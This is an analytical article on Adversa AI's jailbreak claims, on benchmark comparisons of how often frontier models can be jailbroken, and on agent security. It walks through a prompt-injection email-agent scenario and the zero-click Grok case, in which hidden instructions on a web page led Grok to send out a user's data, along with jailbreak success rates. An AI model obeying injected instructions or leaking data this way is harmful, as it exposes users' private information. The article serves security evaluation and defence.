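Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are almost level on single prompts, but over several turns Nova has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok has the highest. A ranking can therefore change greatly depending on whether testers use one prompt or several. Adversa's tables mix the two conditions, since its testers used follow-up questions on Grok in 2024 and needed two requests for Gemini in 2025. Conley and Chang's margins of error on single prompts are at most about two percentage points, but their rates depend on a set of prompts that Cisco chose partly for difficulty. They also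 tested models without the extra filters that a finished product may have.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured whether jailbreaks work across many questions, which is closer to what a serious attacker would want. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. They ran 1,000 random combinations of these and 500 guided by experts on each of four models, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They called a jailbreak universal across questions if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

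| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for random search. The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound for models that the team never broke. The pattern resembles Adversa's of early 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of Google and xAI. The results of Adversa's four attacks may therefore have been roughly right, but only a test of this size can show that. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful, so the two zeros don't mean that these models are secure.

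### Any frontier model in under four hours

Adversa AI's *Break your AI before attackers do* also lists the four-hour claim among the selling points of the company's automated testing platform, so it isn't clear whether the figure refers to people, software or both. Whether the claim is plausible depends mostly on what "break" means.

The claim is probably true of most models if one forbidden answer is enough. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has results for models that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026. In tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, about 50 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and software can make that many in far less than four hours.

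Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded. The success rate against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, was 0.3%. About three-quarters of the contestants never broke any model, so breaking one quickly still depends on skill or many attempts.

Some models can also be jailbroken quickly, with attacks that work on nearly every question. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but complied with 98% to 100% in each area tested under three attacks. Those attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine,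 November 2026) reported similarly that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

The claim is much harder to believe if "break" means finding a reliable jailbreak for the most dangerous topics on the best-defended models. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had broken every system it tested. But the time needed on some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Those models are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. A skilled team using adaptive attacks might succeed where FAR.AI's search failed, but Adversa's product page gives no example of its team or software doing so.

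## AI agents, continuous testing and regulation

When a chatbot explains how to hotwire a car, a person still has to do it. Polyakov argues that this safeguard disappears when the model is an agent that can act on its own. He told Tangermann in February 2025 that "every vulnerability turns into a security breach waiting to happen" once models make real decisions.

Polyakov's example was an agent that answers email automatically. An attacker emails it an instruction to send a malicious link to every security chief in the owner's contact list. If the model is vulnerable to any jailbreak, he said, the agent "blindly executes the attack".

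### Four steps from an email to a breach

The attack works only if four things happen, and each has its own defences:

| Step | In the email example | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives | The agent opens a stranger's email | Filtering mail, or letting the agent read only known senders |
| The model obeys it | The model treats the text as an order | Training against prompt injection, or keeping outside text apart from instructions |
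| The agent has the permission it needs | It can read the contact list and write to anyone on it | Giving the agent only the access its job requires |
| Nothing blocks the action | The messages go out | Human approval, limits on recipients and links, or software that blocks suspicious actions |

Polyakov calls the hostile email a jailbreak, but it is a prompt injection. A model resists jailbreaks by refusing forbidden requests. Sending a link to a contact is an ordinary, permitted task for an email agent. A model that would never explain how to build a bomb might still send the link, so resistance to jailbreaks is not enough to make an agent safe.

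Even an agent whose model is easy to jailbreak can be kept from sending malicious links on its own. If the agent can only save drafts, which its owner reads and sends, an attacker may get it to write a malicious draft, but no link goes out unless the owner sends it.

Polyakov's case is stronger if he means that the model is the hardest step to fix. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from text in an email, so developers add guardrails around the weakness instead of removing it. Guardrails that usually work may still fail against repeated attempts. If a model obeys 2% of hostile emails, and each is an independent try, an attacker who sends 100 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

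He also said that the risk "isn't theoretical", but he was more cautious in a report he co-wrote the following year. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) found that confirmed real-world incidents came mostly through the software supply chain, meaning the packages, connectors and marketplaces that agents depend on. Attacks that lead from an injected instruction to a harmful action were "still mostly lab-demonstrated", so the email example is a forecast. They added that this was no reason to relax.

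### The Grok data theft

Adversa AI published a live example, *Zero-click Grok data theft*, on 20 August 2026. In it, a user asks xAI's Grok to summarise an attacker's web page that contains hidden instructions, and Grok sends the user's data to the attacker. "Zero-click" means the user sees no warning and approves nothing, although they do have to ask Grok to read the page.

The attack exposed the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had typed in that conversation. The demonstration did not reach the user's other conversations, although Adversa's title refers to "chat histories".

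Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not respond to a request for comment for The Register's article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

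Adversa said the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026). If that means 8 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64%. Even 19% would be bad for a flaw that an attacker can exploit just by putting up a web page. The failures came from technical errors, not from Grok refusing or a filter blocking the attack. Cyber Security News also noted that nobody had reported criminals using the attack.

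Adversa tried the same technique on Google's Gemini and got it to describe how to build an incendiary weapon, which Gemini normally refuses to do. But Adversa could not steal user data as it had from Grok, because Gemini's tool for running code cannot access outside websites, Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register. Since Grok had leaked data without giving a forbidden answer, the two results are good evidence that a jailbreak score can't replace a test of the whole agent.

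Adversa AI recommends five protections, all of them in the software around the model:

- Let the agent read untrusted material only in a separate session that has no tools or passwords.
- Require approval for actions that are irreversible or send data out, and show the approver exactly what will happen. If nobody is there to approve, refuse.
- Record every use of a tool in full.
- Raise an alarm at suspicious sequences, such as reading an unknown page, running code and then contacting a new address.
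- Before buying an agent, ask the vendor whether it keeps the output of tools separate from instructions.

The separate session and the approval rule can prevent a theft. The records mostly help afterwards, and an alarm helps only if a person or program responds before the data is gone. Ordinary Grok users can add few of these protections themselves. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) advises them to be wary of summaries of unfamiliar pages, keep passwords and sensitive details out of chats, and disconnect any email or storage account that the assistant doesn't need.

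Adversa withheld the working attack. This is responsible while the flaw is open, but outsiders have only a video and a description, so they can't simply rerun the test. Earlier reports make the finding more believable. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (December 2024), the programmer Simon Willison relayed another researcher's account of Grok flaws that could leak data through prompt injection. xAI had closed all of that researcher's reports as "Informational". The problem isn't limited to xAI. Ars Technica reported in the same week that other researchers had got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox.

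### The AI Risk Quadrant

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov's report of 3 June 2026 presents the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which rates whole agents instead of models. It covers 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to agents that run business processes. Each agent gets three scores:

- Attack surface, from 1 to 10, is how easily someone could compromise the agent. It combines ten factors, such as the outside data the agent reads and the tools it runs, and goes up if anyone has published an attack on that product.
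- Blast radius, from 1 to 10, is how much damage a compromised agent could do, for example by running code, using stored passwords or changing live systems.
- Defence, from 0 to 15, gives up to three points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

An automated pipeline of AI systems gathers vendors' documentation, vulnerability records and published research and calculates the scores from them, according to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*. People review the results that the pipeline flags and approve the final list. The scores cover each product's documented default settings, so a company that has tightened those settings may be safer than its agent's score suggests. Adversa AI's home page for the project, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, describes AIRQ as "Not a penetration test or hands-on security audit", so the word "Tested" in SecurityWeek's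 headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, is wrong.

AIRQ's best-known figure is that 98% of the agents have the "lethal trifecta", Willison's 2025 term for access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders and a way to send information out. These are the conditions for a theft like the one from Grok. AIRQ counts the three capabilities whether or not a defence covers them, and doesn't measure how often the model obeys hostile text, so the figure doesn't show that anyone broke into these agents, or could. Neelou and colleagues go too far when they write that one hostile document "can compromise almost any agent in production". The figure is also higher because they left out purely chat-based products.

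The other headline figure is that only 11% of the agents are "Fortified Leaders", with both a large attack surface and strong defences. Another 33% have strong defences and a smaller attack surface, which should make them safer, so 44% of the agents reach AIRQ's threshold for adequate defence. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) treated the 11% as the pass rate.

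Two more of the report's findings are weaker than they look. Neelou and colleagues state that 83% of claimed defences are "not publicly verifiable". Neelou told Help Net Security that verification means evidence from public sources, not vendors' confidential documents. The figure supports a fair complaint about secrecy, but a defence can work without public proof. They also report that whether an agent runs tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. This is partly a result of how blast radius is defined, since the score largely measures whether an agent runs code, reaches files and holds passwords.

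AIRQ also combines the three scores into one number. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence, the formula is:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A higher score is supposed to be better, and Adversa AI suggests reading 6 or more as minimal risk and under 3 as critical risk. But the score rises in proportion to the blast radius (B), so an agent that can do more damage gets a better result. An agent with the worst possible attack surface and blast radius, 10 each, and no defences scores 3.3, or "high risk". A modest agent with an attack surface of 3, a blast radius of 2 and a defence score of 10 gets 2.3, or "critical risk". Adversa says the score measures how much capability a company can responsibly take on, so agents that do little score lower. That may be useful to measure, but the risk labels don't fit it, and a buyer would do better to look at the three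 separate scores.

### Whether any model can be made secure

Polyakov's public position has become more modest. In an October 2023 interview with the website SafetyDetectives, which Adversa AI (2023) summarised, he compared his company's platform to a medieval castle and spoke of "ensuring not a single breach". On an undated page, *Secure ML, AI, LLM*, Adversa AI warns that releasing AI without "fail-proof" design is dangerous.

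In the 2026 report, Neelou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They write that prompt injection "has no deterministic fix" and expect this to remain true. They advise companies to use agents anyway and "contain what we cannot prevent", which in practice means focusing less on filtering the agent's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach and send out.

This position is better supported. Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the jailbreak problem, and the position is more consistent with Adversa's own claim that it can break any frontier model in under four hours. Neelou and colleagues further claim that limited access and checks on outgoing data would together break most attack chains. This is plausible, but they did not test it by attacking agents that had those controls.

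Polyakov does not always distinguish safety from security, and his verdict on Grok 3 treated them as one scale. His 2024 remark about Grok implies a more useful distinction, in which safety concerns what a chatbot should refuse and security concerns whether an attacker can bypass those refusals. Agents bring the two closer together, because the same hostile text might produce a harmful answer in one product and lead to a theft in another.

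### The case for continuous testing

Adversa recommends testing AI systems continuously instead of once before release, and its Gemini results support this. Its success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August 2026, and it could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both. A buyer still relying on the June result in August would have overestimated that rate. Changes can also make an agent less safe, for instance when its owner connects it to a new data source. Neelou and colleagues recommend a new assessment after every major release and a full audit each quarter.

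A product can also have weaknesses that a test of its main model would miss. In 2025 Adversa AI claimed that attackers could manipulate how GPT-5 routed requests between models so that a weaker one answered.

The company's figures for what ordinary tests miss are less convincing. Adversa AI advertises one article by claiming that chatbot red teaming leaves 85% of an agent's attack surface exposed, and another by claiming that testing only for prompt injection ignores 90% of the risk. The second article lists ten attack surfaces, so the 90% may be nine out of ten. If so, the figure is based on counting every surface as equally dangerous, although AIRQ's own weights differ between surfaces.

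Continuous testing can show whether an agent is improving only if some of the tests stay the same. A sensible programme would repeat a fixed set of attacks, with a fixed number of tries, and add new attacks separately.

Polyakov also thinks that AI developers need outside help. In a press quotation on Adversa AI's site, he said that most engineers working on AI "don't understand the new attack vectors". He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells such help.

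### Standards work and regulation

Polyakov's standards work is mostly recent. On 14 February 2025, Adversa AI (2025) announced that it was sponsoring the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and that Polyakov had joined the coalition's governing board. CoSAI is an industry group that publishes guidance on securing AI, and its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the board seat came with a sponsorship, it is weak evidence of what his peers think of his research.

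Polyakov belongs to the OWASP project behind the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates individual flaws, whereas AIRQ rates whole agents. He takes part in the discussion through his positions there, in CoSAI's workstream on agents and at IEEE, but those positions don't show which recommendations are his.

There is little public record of Polyakov's views on regulation, and much of it concerns voluntary guidance. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by 15 September on a planned framework for managing AI risk. Neelou and Polyakov (2021) responded with *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176*, in which they referred NIST to their report on a decade of AI security research.

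Adversa also commented on the framework's second draft, which NIST released in August 2022. It asked NIST to extend the part on security and resilience, and argued that testers need a common baseline to control the coverage and quality of their work. It offered its own list of standard vulnerabilities, drawn from 5,000 academic papers. Adversa was right to ask for a baseline, and its chatbot comparisons would have been more useful if they had followed one.

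In the October 2023 SafetyDetectives interview, Polyakov acknowledged that the GDPR and the CCPA, the privacy laws of the European Union and California, are important in shaping AI security. Neither law is specifically about AI. These statements don't include a position on any particular AI law or on whether governments should require red teaming.

The 2026 report addresses companies, not governments, but it is relevant to anyone writing such rules. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's security certificates and its agent's defences, once they set monitoring aside. They attribute this to the certificates mainly covering how the company runs itself. If that is right, regulators would learn little about whether an agent can resist an attack from a rule that requires only a certificate.

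### What Adversa sells

Adversa AI used to earn its money mainly by finding weaknesses. It now also sells software that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. Its advertising connects the two businesses: "What we break in the lab, the runtime blocks by default". An alarming finding can therefore bring in customers for both.

In the Grok post, for example, Adversa AI follows its advice to defenders by writing that only a few tools combine the controls it considers most important, and recommends its own. The company reports that it recreated the Grok attack against a coding agent and that its software stopped the attack. It doesn't say how many trials it ran or how often the software blocks legitimate work.

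AIRQ has a similar conflict of interest, because Adversa AI leads the project and all three lead authors have ties to the company. Neelou and colleagues call AIRQ "independent" and "vendor-neutral", and Help Net Security repeated that independent researchers had produced it. Adversa may well be independent of the companies whose agents it rates. The contributors also include people from NIST, OWASP, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Cisco and CrowdStrike also sell security products.

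The report ranks coding agents, which Adversa's software protects, as one of the two riskiest classes. Adversa's researchers have published flaws in several of them, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Since a published attack raises a product's attack surface score, Adversa's research can worsen the ratings of products the company offers to protect. There is no sign that this has biased the scores, and a high risk rating is reasonable because coding agents run commands on their users' machines.

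AIRQ is easier to check than Adversa's other recent work on agents because the company publishes the formula, the weights and a profile of each agent. A vendor or rival researcher can recalculate a score and dispute the evidence for it. Only someone with the withheld details can repeat the exact Grok attack. xAI received the report but has not publicly confirmed or denied the flaw. Outsiders cannot check the four-hour claim or the claim that Adversa's software stopped the attack. Adversa could publish how many attacks its software blocked, how many it missed and how many harmless actions it stopped.
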